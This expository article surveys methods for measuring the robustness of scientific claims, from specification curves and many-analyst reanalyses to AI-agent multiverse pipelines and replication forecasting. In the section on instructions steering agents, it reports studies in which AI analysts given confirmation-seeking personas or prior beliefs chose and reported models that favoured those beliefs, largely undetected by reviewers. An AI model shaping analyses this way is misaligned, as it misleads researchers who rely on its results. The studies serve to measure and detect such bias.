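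They also added a test of whether, across the whole curve, the median estimate or the share of significant results is more extreme than one would expect if the true effect were zero in every specification. For experiment A, an analyst could randomly flip the signs of the volunteers' slowdowns and re-run the whole grid after each set of flips, since speeding up and slowing down would be equally likely if noise had no effect. The comparison accounts for the overlap between specifications because every scrambled dataset goes through the same grid.

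Simonsohn and colleagues, as quoted by Linde and colleagues, say the specifications included should be "theoretically justified, statistically valid and non-redundant". The first condition excludes options that don't suit the question, and the second excludes analyses like the rank test on five people.

The third condition can change the score a lot. Time limits of 3,000 and 5,000 ms both have precedents in published papers, but no volunteer in experiment A took longer than 2,000 ms, so these limits would produce exactly the same datasets as the 2,000 ms limit. Adding them would copy its four significant results twice, and the share supported would rise from 5/11 to 13/19, or 68%. A program that collected options from the literature without checking for duplicates would make this mistake often.

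### One dataset, many analysts

In the other main design, several researchers receive the same data and question, and each chooses one analysis. Nobody has to list the options in advance, and the spread of results shows roughly how much the result might depend on who analysed the data. In the best-known early example, from 2018, 29 teams analysed whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant bias and nine did not.

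A single example may not be typical, because organisers could have picked a dataset on which they expected people to disagree. To address this, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) drew a stratified random sample of 100 studies from the SCORE project for *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*. The studies appeared between 2009 and 2018 in fields such as economics, psychology, political science and education. For each study, the organisers gave one claim, the original paper and the data to at least five analysts. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses.

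Each analyst had two tasks. The first was to analyse the data however they thought best and decide whether the data supported the claim. The second was to produce one statistic that the organisers could compare with the original, which they did using *Cohen's d*, the size of an effect divided by the typical spread between people. They counted two results as the same if their *d* values were within 0.05 of each other, and also tried a looser margin of 0.20. (Tightening the time limit from 2,000 to 1,000 ms moves experiment A's *d* from 0.76 to 0.46 but B's only from 1.83 to 1.85, so only B's result would count as unchanged.)

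| What counts as agreeing with the original | Reanalyses that agreed | Studies where every reanalysis agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect within ±0.05 | 34% | 5% |
| Effect within ±0.20 | 57% | 23% |
| Same conclusion | 74% | 34% |

In 24% of the reanalyses, the conclusion changed to no effect or an inconclusive result, and in 2% it changed to an effect in the opposite direction. So a second analyst will often disagree about the size of an effect and sometimes about whether there is one, but hardly ever about its direction.

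The share of claims that every analyst upheld, 34%, depends on the number of analysts. If 80% of all analysts would uphold a claim, the chance that five out of five uphold it is only 0.8⁵, or 33%. With ten analysts the chance falls to 11%. Sala-i-Martin found the same problem in extreme bounds, where each extra regression was another chance to fail. If only a majority of the analysts must agree, 80 of the 100 claims pass.

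A robustness score is useful only if some claims are more robust than others, and the votes suggest that they are. If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing, whatever the claim, about 22% of claims would have won unanimous agreement and about 88% would have won a majority. The actual figures were 34% and 80%, so more claims than expected were unanimous and more failed to win a majority, as would happen if robustness varied. This calculation is rough because it assumes five analysts per claim, and some claims had more.

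Experimental results were more robust to reanalysis than those of observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without intervening. Aczel and colleagues found that 44% of reanalyses of experiments came within 0.05 of the original effect, against 28% for observational studies. Nearly half of the experimental claims were supported by every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of the observational ones. This is probably because experimenters control more of the conditions and measure fewer variables, which leaves analysts with fewer choices.

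Analysts who rated their statistical skills highly departed from the original results about as often as the others. Reviewers rated many of the analyses, and those rated high quality upheld the original claims slightly less often than those rated medium quality, though this may be noise. Larger samples didn't reduce the disagreement either, which fits Leamer's point about misspecification uncertainty.

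The new effects also tended to be smaller. The average *d* was 0.73 in the original papers and 0.49 in the reanalyses, and the medians were 0.43 and 0.35. The original authors may have chosen analyses that gave larger effects, or the new analysts may have leaned towards smaller ones. The data cannot separate these explanations.

The sample probably makes the literature look more reliable than it is, because the organisers left out studies whose data they could not obtain and studies whose results had failed to reproduce under the original analysis. The analysts had also read the original paper, which may have drawn them towards its methods, although some may have wanted to find something new. The study is exploratory and includes no significance tests, so the differences between groups are better read as hypotheses.

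Brodeur, Mikola, Cook and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar figure in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*. They assessed 110 articles from leading journals, published in 2022 and 2023 according to Saunders's *Half the Building Is Still Standing*. More than 85% were computationally reproducible. In robustness checks, 72% of the statistically significant results stayed significant and kept their sign.

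The 72% is close to a share supported, while the 74% from Aczel and colleagues counts analysts' own verdicts, so the two figures may be similar partly by coincidence. About a quarter of the articles that Brodeur and colleagues assessed contained non-trivial coding errors. If correcting the code changes a result, the original result was wrong, and scoring it as fragile would confuse errors with debatable assumptions.

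Both designs are hard to scale. Aczel and colleagues offered analysts 100 dollars per reanalysis and spent several rounds recruiting them, but got only five reanalyses of most claims. Both designs also need the original data. In another large study from the same year, only 24% of papers came with complete data and code, according to *Credible Research in the Social and Behavioral Sciences in Nature Collection 2026* (2026), a summary by LMU Munich's open science centre. AI agents can reduce the labour, but they need the original data too.

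### Which specifications belong in the grid

The analyst who built the small grid decided that a limit of 1,000 ms was defensible and that a rank test on five people was not. Other analysts might decide differently, which would change the share of analyses that support the conclusion. McAleer and Pagan's complaint about Leamer, that somebody has to choose which assumptions may vary, applies here too.

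Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) argue that two defensible specifications belong in the same grid only if they are also *equivalent*, meaning that they measure the same thing, estimate the same effect and do so with similar precision. If they are not, their results may differ for reasons unrelated to the robustness of the claim, and the grid can make the claim look more fragile than it is.

Short and colleagues illustrate this with two common ways of scoring a behavioural task: the proportion of correct answers, and *d′*, which corrects for a tendency to say yes. Someone who says "yes, I saw that word" to everything will get every old word right but have a *d′* of zero. Both scores are defensible, and a treatment could easily affect one and not the other.

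Control variables cause more trouble, because adding one can change the question the analysis answers. Suppose an economist estimates the effect of education on income. Without a control for occupation, the estimate includes the benefit of getting into a better-paid job. With the control, it includes only income differences between people in the same job. The second estimate could be much smaller, and that would be no reason to doubt the first. Del Giudice and Gangestad would put such analyses in separate grids.

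Auspurg (2025) made a similar criticism of Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), who had run very large grids on questions in political science and reported that the results varied widely. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe the exchange in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?* Once Auspurg specified exactly which quantity the analysis should estimate, many of the models turned out to be unjustified, and these had produced much of the variation. Auspurg and Brüderl had already found the same in the soccer data, where results varied far less among the analyses that plausibly addressed the same question.

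Defenders of wide grids reply that the right width depends on the grid's purpose. Rohrer and colleagues argue that a critic who wants to know what a researcher might have reported should include everything the researcher might plausibly have tried, even analyses that answer slightly different questions. Researchers often state their hypotheses vaguely and settle on the exact question along the way, so the choice of question can also change the result. Short and colleagues likewise think that a grid that keeps such analyses can be appropriate for investigating why the findings in a literature fail to replicate.

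Pruning is also open to abuse. Rohrer and colleagues note that social scientists are often unsure which variables cause which, and so can't say whether two specifications are equivalent. In the worst case, they may keep the specifications that support their result. Even without cheating, "every researcher may end up with their own multiverse". Orben and Przybylski (2019) ran a specification curve analysis on three datasets about teenagers' use of digital technology and concluded that any link with well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues (2022) disagreed with some of their choices, ran their own analysis on the same datasets and found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls.

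Both sides have a point, as the small grid shows. Suppose an analyst adds a time limit of 500 ms, and only the first three volunteers on each list were that fast. The rank test can't reach significance with three people, so the analyst discards it. That leaves two extra t-tests, one with the first volunteer and one without, which give p = 0.07 and 0.13 in experiment B. All three volunteers slowed down, but three people are too few to show it. The time limit also changes the question from whether noise slows people to whether it slows unusually fast people.

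Suppose instead that a different analyst adds a third option for the choice of volunteers, which is to drop anyone who got faster with the noise, on the grounds that they can't have been paying attention. This is circular, because it removes the evidence against the claim. In experiment A, this option adds five valid specifications, and all five are significant.

| Grid | Share supported, experiment A | Share supported, experiment B |
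|---|---|---|
| The original eleven specifications | 45% | 100% |
| With the 500 ms limit added | 38% | 85% |
| With "drop anyone who got faster" added | 63% | 100% |

One bad option can therefore make a robust claim look weaker or a fragile one look stronger. The two experiments are 55 percentage points apart on the original grid. If A's analyst had used the third grid and B's analyst the second, the gap would have been only 22 points.

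For a robustness score, the narrow grid seems better in principle, because disagreement between answers to different questions is poor evidence against any of them. But a language model mostly learns claims as sentences, such as "education raises income", which rarely specify the exact quantity being estimated. A wide grid partly measures how far a reader can rely on the sentence as written, which may also be worth knowing. Reporting the two shares separately would at least show whether a claim is fragile or just vague.

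Whichever grid the scorers use, they need to set the rules for including options before they see any results, and apply the same rules to every claim. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) is a tutorial that proposes asking many researchers to suggest the options, so that no single team can quietly add or omit the ones that matter. This makes it harder to steer the results deliberately, but it protects less against a bad habit that a whole field shares.

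## AI agents that test robustness at scale

Running a full grid takes a lot of work, even with the original data and code. The teams in the project by Brodeur and colleagues spent an average of 13 days on each article. AI agents can now do much of this work. An agent is a language model that reads files, writes and runs code, and uses the output to decide what to do next.

In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used agents to run a multiverse analysis of 324 finance and accounting papers. The papers rely on 13 *natural experiments*, events that changed conditions for some firms or investors but not others. In 2005, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission lifted some limits on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for every third stock in a large index. Dozens of papers have since compared the affected firms with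 the rest. Because so many papers share a setting, Gao and Xiao could also examine what else distinguishes robust claims from fragile ones.

### From a paper to a score

The agents take one main claim from each paper and work through five steps.

1. Rebuild the data. One agent searches for the authors' data and code. It found some for only 20 of the 324 papers, and only eight of those included data. For the others, a second agent reconstructs the dataset from public sources and commercial databases. It may compare its sample sizes and summary statistics with the published ones, but it may not estimate the effect, so it can't adjust the data to get a particular answer.
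2. Reproduce the estimate. Another agent runs the analysis that the authors describe. If the result is more than about 10% off, an auditing agent looks for mistakes, but it may not try other specifications in search of a closer match.
3. List the choices. A further agent lists every choice that could affect the estimate, with the options a careful analyst might take. The median paper has 26 choices and 215 options.
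4. Rate the options and fix the grid. A separate agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, using the three conditions of Simonsohn and colleagues. It rated 21% of the options invalid. It then picks the four to eight choices it considers most consequential and combines their remaining options in every possible way. It also picks the significance test. All this happens before any agent estimates an alternative specification.
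5. Run and audit. One agent writes the code for the whole grid, and another checks the code and recalculates three specifications at random. The first audit found errors in 49 papers that made the estimates unreliable, and agents had to fix them before the grid could pass.

The median grid has 192 specifications. A typical paper took about 22 hours and used 88 agents, most of which only ran checks. The agents ran on two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5.

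The score is the share supported. Suppose paper $i$ has $N_i$ specifications that measure what its authors meant to measure, and call that set $C_i$. Specification $c$ gives an estimate $b_{ic}$ with p-value $p_{ic}$, and the published estimate is $\hat\beta_i$. Then

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{c \in C_i} \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{sign}(b_{ic}) = \mathrm{sign}(\hat\beta_i)\}\cdot \mathbf{1}\{p_{ic} < 0.10\},$$

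where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not.

The threshold of 0.10 is looser than the usual 0.05, and it raises Experiment A's share supported from 5/11 (45%) to 8/11 (73%). Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same threshold.

### What the agents found in finance

Of the 324 claims, 306 assert an effect in a particular direction. The agents reproduced 42% of these, getting the published sign, a p-value of at most 0.10 and an estimate close to the published one. Across all the grids, which contain 62,409 specifications, the mean share of specifications that supported the claim was 25% and the median was 15%. For 23% of the claims, no specification supported the claim. Estimates kept the published sign much more often, in 68% of specifications on average.

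If an effect were zero and the tests were accurate, about 5% of specifications would support the claim by chance and about half would have the right sign. The 16 papers that reported *no* effect had a mean share of 7%. The 25% is therefore well above chance, but far below the 72% of significant results that passed the robustness checks of Brodeur and colleagues.

One likely reason for the difference is that a grid changes several choices at once. Among the claims that the agents reproduced, the original specification supported the claim in 81% of cases. The shortfall was mainly because the grid often used a stricter significance test than the original analysis. The figure fell to 64% with one choice changed and to 47% with three or more. Conventional robustness tables change one choice at a time, so they make claims look more robust than a full grid does.

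Another reason is that the agents often failed to rebuild the right dataset. They reproduced 15 of 18 claims when they had the authors' data or code, but only 39% of the rest. When they failed, their sample size usually differed from the published one by more than 1%. The mean share supported was 41% for reproduced claims and 14% for the others. A low score can therefore mean either that the claim is fragile or that the agents analysed the wrong data. A developer using these scores should probably discard those for claims the agents could not reproduce.

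The agent that rated the options does not seem to have been too strict. It excluded at least one of the authors' own options in 259 papers, but restoring those options raised the mean share supported only from 23% to 26%.

In 16% of the claims, a single choice decided the result, meaning that at least half of the specifications supported the claim under one option and at most 10% did under another. One such claim came from a paper on a law that different states adopted in different years. Three modern statistical methods for studying such laws passed the audit. The claim held in 100% of the specifications using the first method, 81% using the second and 2% using the third. Its overall score of 61% averages over methods that gave very different results, so it should not be read as moderate robustness. Across all the papers, the definition of the outcome was the most influential choice more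 often than any other.

### Which papers were more robust

Gao and Xiao then compared the scores with features of the papers, including whether they study a first-order or second-order effect and which research design they use. An event's *first-order* effect is the thing it changes directly, such as the amount of short selling. A *second-order* effect, such as a lower share price, follows from that change. Most of the papers use *difference-in-differences*, which compares how affected and unaffected firms changed over time. A few use *regression discontinuity*, which compares firms just above and just below a cutoff.

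| Feature of the paper | Difference in share supported | p |
|---|---|---|
| First-order effect rather than second-order | +35 points | 0.063 |
| Regression discontinuity rather than difference-in-differences | +25 points | 0.034 |
| Published t-statistic 2.7 times as large | +20 points | < 0.001 |
| Authors' data or code available | +20 points | 0.014 |
| Journal outside two standard rankings rather than a top journal | −8 points | 0.054 |

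The first two rows are the weakest evidence because each depends on only eight claims. All eight regression discontinuity papers study the same event, the yearly reshuffling of two stock indexes. Compared with difference-in-differences papers on that event, their advantage falls to 19 points and is no longer significant. The t-statistic is the most reliable predictor, partly because a result far above the significance threshold can weaken more before it fails.

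The journal made almost no difference to the share supported once Gao and Xiao accounted for the other features. Claims about heavily studied events were no less robust than claims about rarely studied ones. Together, the features explain only about 18% of the variation in scores, so a claim's fragility seems to depend mostly on details of the individual study.

Authors often do not discuss those details. For each paper, an agent picked the four to six choices that most threatened the claim and searched for what the authors said about them. They said nothing about 42% of the 1,855 choices and gave a reason or a check for only 7%. For another 18%, they made a testable statement that the agents' re-run did not support. The comparison is a little unfair to the authors, because the agent picked the choices after seeing the grid's results. A second AI coder was also more lenient. In a sample where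 the first coder found that authors said nothing about 42% of the choices, the second put the figure at 34%. Even so, these papers often give readers no hint of where the main claim is weakest.

Gao and Xiao warn that a low share does not show that a claim is false. Some defensible options make the data noisier or make the estimate answer a slightly different question, and either can make a real effect look non-significant. Only 12 of the 306 claims held in every specification. They also worry that if referees expect every result to survive every check, authors will report only the checks that pass.

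### What changes when the data are available

A companion study, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), applied a similar pipeline to ten papers from a management journal, all of which came with their data. The agents reproduced every paper's original estimates and then ran 1,755 specifications, this time with a threshold of 0.05. The share supported still ranged from 0% to 78%. The average across the ten papers was 26%, counting only the better-supported result for the two papers that had two. Badly rebuilt data are therefore unlikely to explain all of the fragility in the finance papers, although this sample was small and some of its papers were hand-picked.

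The score can miss problems that are visible in individual cases. One paper's estimate was positive in all 216 specifications, but typically only about half the published size. Another paper had a share supported of 47%, one of the highest of the ten, but 90 of its 91 supporting specifications also found an "effect" before the action that was supposed to have caused it. The specifications shared a flaw, so their agreement was what Wimsatt called illusory robustness. A score would be safer to rely on if it came with checks of this kind.

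A model from a different company then repeated the whole process and reached the same verdict on six of the ten papers. For one of the others, the share supported was 10% in the first analysis and 46% in the second. The second model never proposed a control for existing trends, which the first had included in every specification. For another paper, the figures were 0% and 38% because the models chose different significance tests. The finance study analyzed each paper only once, so its individual scores may be just as uncertain.

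In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simpler task. For each of 180 studies from the SCORE project, they gave Claude Opus 4.7 the paper, one claim and the data. The model analysed each study five times and produced a usable effect size for 169 studies. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of these, but its average effect size was within 0.05 of the original in only 24%. The 24% figure is low partly because some of the data came from later replications.

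Human analysts had already reanalysed 82 of the studies for Aczel and colleagues' project. On these studies, the model agreed with the original conclusion 95% of the time, while the humans did so 83% of the time. The model may have stayed closer to the original authors' approach, whereas the humans were free to choose their own, so its higher agreement does not make it the better analyst. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones, but at only 0.11 with the humans'.

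Removing the methods section made almost no difference, and even with only the abstract, 22% of the effect sizes came within 0.05. The abstract and data may usually suggest an obvious analysis, or the model may have remembered some of the papers. Gao and Xiao could not rule out memory in the finance study either. Remembering a paper could make a score too generous if the agent leans towards the published answer, or too harsh if it recalls a famous critique.

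### How instructions and habits steer the agents

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested whether an agent's instructions change its conclusions. They ran 4,946 analyses on three datasets: the soccer red cards, a trial of AI help for programmers, and a US election survey. Each agent received one of five *personas*, which described the attitude it should take. These ranged from suspecting that the hypothesis was false to seeking the strongest possible evidence for it by any means short of making up data.

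Changing from the sceptical persona to the most confirmation-seeking one raised the share of analyses supporting the hypothesis by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming trial. A separate AI auditor read the full record of every analysis and rejected about a third, including 57% of those from the most confirmation-seeking persona. Auditing narrowed the gap between the personas but did not close it.

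Nobody building a robustness score would tell agents to look for support for a hypothesis, so a milder test by Bertran and colleagues is more relevant. They found only modest differences when they merely told agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible. But Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that a belief alone could be enough to shift agents' estimates. They gave agents opposite beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. On immigration, the gap between the agents' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between those of human researchers with opposing views. The agents still disagreed after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

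Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 to report. In the first round, the pro-immigration and anti-immigration agents got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as they decided which models to try next, and diverged further when they chose which one to report. For example, two agents found nearly the same negative relationship between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls for them. Bertran and colleagues may have seen less of this divergence because they did not make every agent fit 100 models. Fitting that many gives an agent's beliefs many chances to influence the result.

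This is hard to catch by reading the final report. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40. The 4,392 specifications on the immigration question that passed review included both positive and negative estimates.

To detect such selection, Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*. If $t_0$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that passed review, then

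$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}.$$

A low m-value means that few reasonable analyses give a result as extreme as the one reported. Among the human analyses of the immigration data, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if researchers had reported typical analyses.

The m-value cannot replace the share supported. Suppose the reported result for experiment A was the t-test on all ten volunteers, with p = 0.039. Three of the eleven specifications have a p-value at least that low, so m is 2 × 3/11, or 0.55. The reported result is therefore quite typical of the grid, even though most of the grid does not support the claim.

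In the finance pipeline, an agent cannot pick a favourite result, because every specification in the grid counts. But an agent's beliefs and habits can still affect which options it lists, and the grid leaves out any option that no agent lists. In a pilot for their companion study, Gao and Xiao had 150 agents analyse the same stock market data. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet chose one type of measure and all of those running on Claude Opus chose another. Every agent fitted a trend across the years, while 58% of human teams on a similar task had calculated relative changes. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged this.

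A list that people write in advance has gaps too. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that builds the list from code that agents have already written. It extracts each decision from the code, merges decisions that differ only in wording, and groups those that answer the same question. It refers uncertain merges to a person. It also flags decisions that appear in an agent's code but not in its written report. The agents in the study by Bertran and colleagues produced about 1,120 such decisions, and Balaji and colleagues report that about a third did not fit the fixed list of categories used to analyse them. The system cannot recover a choice that every agent made in the same way, so it would help to include agents from several companies and some code written by humans.

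### What a budget would buy

The ten papers in the companion study cost 553 dollars in total, about 55 dollars each. The table compares this with other ways to spend a million dollars.

| Method | Cost | Number per million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Five human reanalyses, at the rate Aczel and colleagues offered | 500 dollars per claim | 2,000 claims |
| Reference set for m-values (Miao and colleagues) | about 100 dollars per question | 10,000 questions |
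| Agent-run grid with the data supplied (Gao and Xiao) | 55 dollars per paper | 18,000 papers |
| One agent's search through 100 models (Miao and colleagues) | 1.68 dollars per search | 595,000 searches |

The cost in the last row is low because it covers one agent's search, with no independently fixed grid. Each finance paper probably cost more than 55 dollars to test, because the agents had to rebuild most of the datasets. Running two or three models on every paper seems wise, given how often their verdicts differed, but it would roughly double or triple the cost.

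The main obstacle is access to data, not money. If 24% of a million empirical papers came with complete data and code, as in the large 2026 study, an agent-run grid for all 240,000 would cost about 13 million dollars. The other 760,000 would be much harder to score. Finance is an unusually favourable field because many researchers use the same commercial databases. Even there, Gao and Xiao had to exclude 228 of the 620 papers they considered (37%) because the data were restricted, hand-collected or otherwise inaccessible. A survey or laboratory experiment cannot be rebuilt from a database at all if its data were never shared.

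Most of the text that a language model learns from is even less directly connected to data. Web pages made up 76% of the Olmo 3 collection, and a page with the claim that noise slows people down rarely links to the volunteers' response times. An agent could sometimes trace the claim to a study and score the study instead. But many claims about subjects such as history, law or bicycle repair were never based on a dataset, so their scores would have to come from the text itself.

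## Estimating fragility from text alone

Suppose the article about experiment A reports that noise slowed ten volunteers by 21 ms, with p = 0.04, and that the author excluded responses slower than 2,000 ms. A reader without the raw data still has three sources of information about how robust the claim is.

In the *reported statistics*, p is just under 0.05, so almost any change that weakens the result will make it non-significant. The *stated assumptions and robustness checks* include the time limit, but the author gives no reason for it and mentions no alternative. *Background knowledge* supplies some of what is missing, because a psychologist would know that some colleagues use 1,000 ms and that a few slow responses can dominate an average. A reader therefore has reason to be suspicious, but can't tell from the text that the slowdown falls to 5 ms under the stricter limit, and an article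 about a sturdier dataset could have exactly the same wording.

The direct way to test such guesses would be to give a model the text of many papers, ask it to predict what share of analyses support each claim, and compare its predictions with multiverse analyses. No such test seems to have been published. The closest is Gao and Xiao's comparison of scores with features of finance papers, in which the features explained only about 18% of the variation in scores. The Center for Open Science also reports that expert and machine predictions in SCORE were only modestly related to robustness, but those were predictions of replication.

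Most of the evidence is about replication rather than fragility. A forecaster can predict replication well by marking down small studies with borderline p-values, without knowing which analysis choices matter. The materials for a direct test of fragility estimates exist. The reusable dataset *repliCATS-SCORE* contains people's judgements and written reasons for 4,000 claims, and Aczel and colleagues measured the robustness of 100 studies from the same project.

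### What a p-value can predict

Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, predicted replication from published test statistics alone. They measure each true effect in units of the study's standard error and call it $z$. The published estimate is $z$ plus random noise, and a replication of the same size adds fresh noise to the same $z$. The replication succeeds if its estimate is significant at the 0.05 level in the original direction. If a p-value corresponds to an estimate of $c$ (1.96 for p = 0.05), the expected chance of success is

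$$r(p) = \frac{\int [1 - \Phi(1.96 - z)]\,\varphi(c - z)\,\pi(z)\,dz}{\int \varphi(c - z)\,\pi(z)\,dz}.$$

Here $\pi(z)$ describes how common each size of true effect is in the field, $\varphi(c - z)$ is how likely noise is to turn $z$ into $c$, and $1 - \Phi(1.96 - z)$ is the chance that an effect of size $z$ replicates. The formula averages that chance over all the true effects that could have produced the published number.

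For example, suppose 80% of the true effects in a field have $z = 0.5$ and 20% have $z = 3$. The small effects replicate 7% of the time and the large ones 85%. A result with p = 0.05 is more likely to be a small effect inflated by noise, and it has a 30% chance of replicating. A result with p = 0.001 is probably a large effect, and it has a 79% chance of replicating.

Journals' preference for significant results makes no difference to $r(p)$, which seems odd at first. Such journals publish more papers with p = 0.04 than with p = 0.4, but they treat all the papers with p = 0.04 alike, so the mix of true effects behind that p-value stays the same. (The preference does distort the overall collection of published results, and Vu and Faridani correct for it when they estimate $\pi(z)$.) These are their estimates for three fields:

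| Published p-value | Experimental economics | Psychology | Experimental social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

If the noise experiments were typical psychology studies, A would have a little over a 22% chance of replicating with ten new volunteers. B's p-value is about 0.0003, which puts its chance between 44% and 80%.

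Vu and Faridani checked their method on 70 studies that other researchers had repeated, after adjusting for the size of the new samples. A statistical test could not distinguish the predictions from perfectly calibrated ones, though with only 70 studies it could have missed a fair amount of miscalibration. The formula uses only one number from each paper, yet it did about as well overall as prediction markets in which academics who could read the papers bet on the same replications. Its average Brier score was 0.216, against 0.220 for the markets (lower is better). It did better than the markets in economics (0.188 against 0.226) and worse in social science (0.217 against 0.190).

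The same number carries some information about robustness, as Gao and Xiao found with published t-statistics. A's $t$ of 2.42 has to fall by only about 0.16 before the result loses significance, while B's has to fall by more than half. But a formula that uses only the p-value gives the same score to every psychology result with p = 0.04, whether or not the result depends on a time limit. A result with a high $t$ can also be fragile, since the Medicaid estimate had a $t$ of 5.5 and still changed sign when 155 people were removed.

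### Forecasts by people, programs and markets

SCORE tested whether readers can learn more from a paper. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) describes two methods that covered 3,000 papers. In Replication Markets, participants answered surveys and traded contracts whose value depended on whether a study replicated. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim, and the organisers combined the members' probability estimates mathematically.

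Both methods had a median AUC of 0.76. The *AUC* is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher score to a randomly chosen claim that replicated than to a randomly chosen one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The markets classified 73% of claims correctly and repliCATS 68%. Mody and colleagues could check the forecasts against only 37 replications, so the 73% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

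The machine methods did worse than the human ones. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, describe three systems that used methods such as simulated markets, statistical models of a paper's features and programs that parse the structure of its argument. The teams had few replication results to learn from, so they designed the systems to predict experts' judgements. The systems' scores matched the spread of the experts' scores modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. Across the human and machine methods, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, found a median correlation of 0.23 between predictions and outcomes, so a typical set of predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation in outcomes. SCORE began in 2019, so the machines'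 failure is weak evidence about current language models.

The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to anyone through its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams could use any automated method to estimate the probability that each new claim would replicate. They received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value, along with hundreds of earlier replication results for training. One claim was that people who see more conflict between their goals feel more pressed for time (p = 0.006).

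| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a replication result | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate, top fifth of scores | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom fifth of scores | – | 33% | 29% |

In the first round, every team would have done better by answering 50% each time. The organisers released the first round's outcomes before the second round, in which the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*, a preprint about the competition. These figures are slightly inflated because they use each team's best entry, which the organisers could identify only after seeing the outcomes.

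To find out what went wrong in the third round, the Center for Open Science split the Brier score into three parts. If a team gives the probability $f_k$ to $n_k$ of the $N$ claims, and a share $o_k$ of those replicate, while $o$ is the share of all claims that replicate, then

$$\text{Brier score} = o(1 - o) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (o_k - o)^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (f_k - o_k)^2.$$

The term $o(1-o)$ measures the difficulty of the task, which hardly changed between rounds. The middle term is *resolution*, which rewards a team for separating claims that replicate from claims that don't. The last term penalizes poor calibration.

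Resolution fell only modestly in the third round, but calibration worsened more. The claims that the teams rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than predicted. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had become used to replication rates above 50%. That can't be the whole explanation, because overestimating every claim by 9 points adds only 0.09², or 0.008, to the score. The subject also changed, from SCORE claims in the first two rounds to claims from a project on health behaviour in the third. With only 41 claims, chance may have contributed too.

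The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone relies on them to evaluate research. That is a modest standard for a tool that would influence what a language model learns. If half of all claims replicate, a calibrated model could reach 0.20 by giving half of the claims a 72% chance of replicating and the other half 28%.

Another approach lets people and programs trade in the same market. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained trading programs on 402 past replications, using 41 features of each claim, such as its statistics, authors and journal. Researchers then traded alongside the programs on 30 new claims. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that these hybrid markets matched or outperformed markets of programs alone, except in marketing and education.

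The evidence for this is thin. When the programs traded alone, they predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, and 17 did. The published prices give a Brier score of 0.249 for the programs and 0.246 for the hybrid markets, so neither was much better than answering 50% for every claim. Chakravorti and colleagues compared average absolute errors, which were 0.47 for the programs and 0.45 for the hybrids. But that measure rewards overconfidence, since giving every claim a 100% chance would have produced an average error of 0.43, lower than either.

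### What background knowledge adds

Academics' knowledge of their subject gave them little advantage over a p-value in the prediction markets, but it may help more with estimating robustness. In *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience*, 38 teams analysed the same brain-imaging data. Two effects had strong support in earlier research, and 81% and 58% of the teams found them. Most teams did not find the effects with weaker support. This is weak evidence, because the study tested only seven hypotheses on that dataset and the teams' knowledge of earlier research may have influenced their analyses. Support in the literature also partly reflects how popular an idea is.

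Knowing who did the analysis seems less useful for estimating fragility. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, 71 teams got widely different results from the same data, and the researchers' expertise did not explain the differences. Scoring papers by their authors' credentials would therefore probably measure reputation more than robustness.

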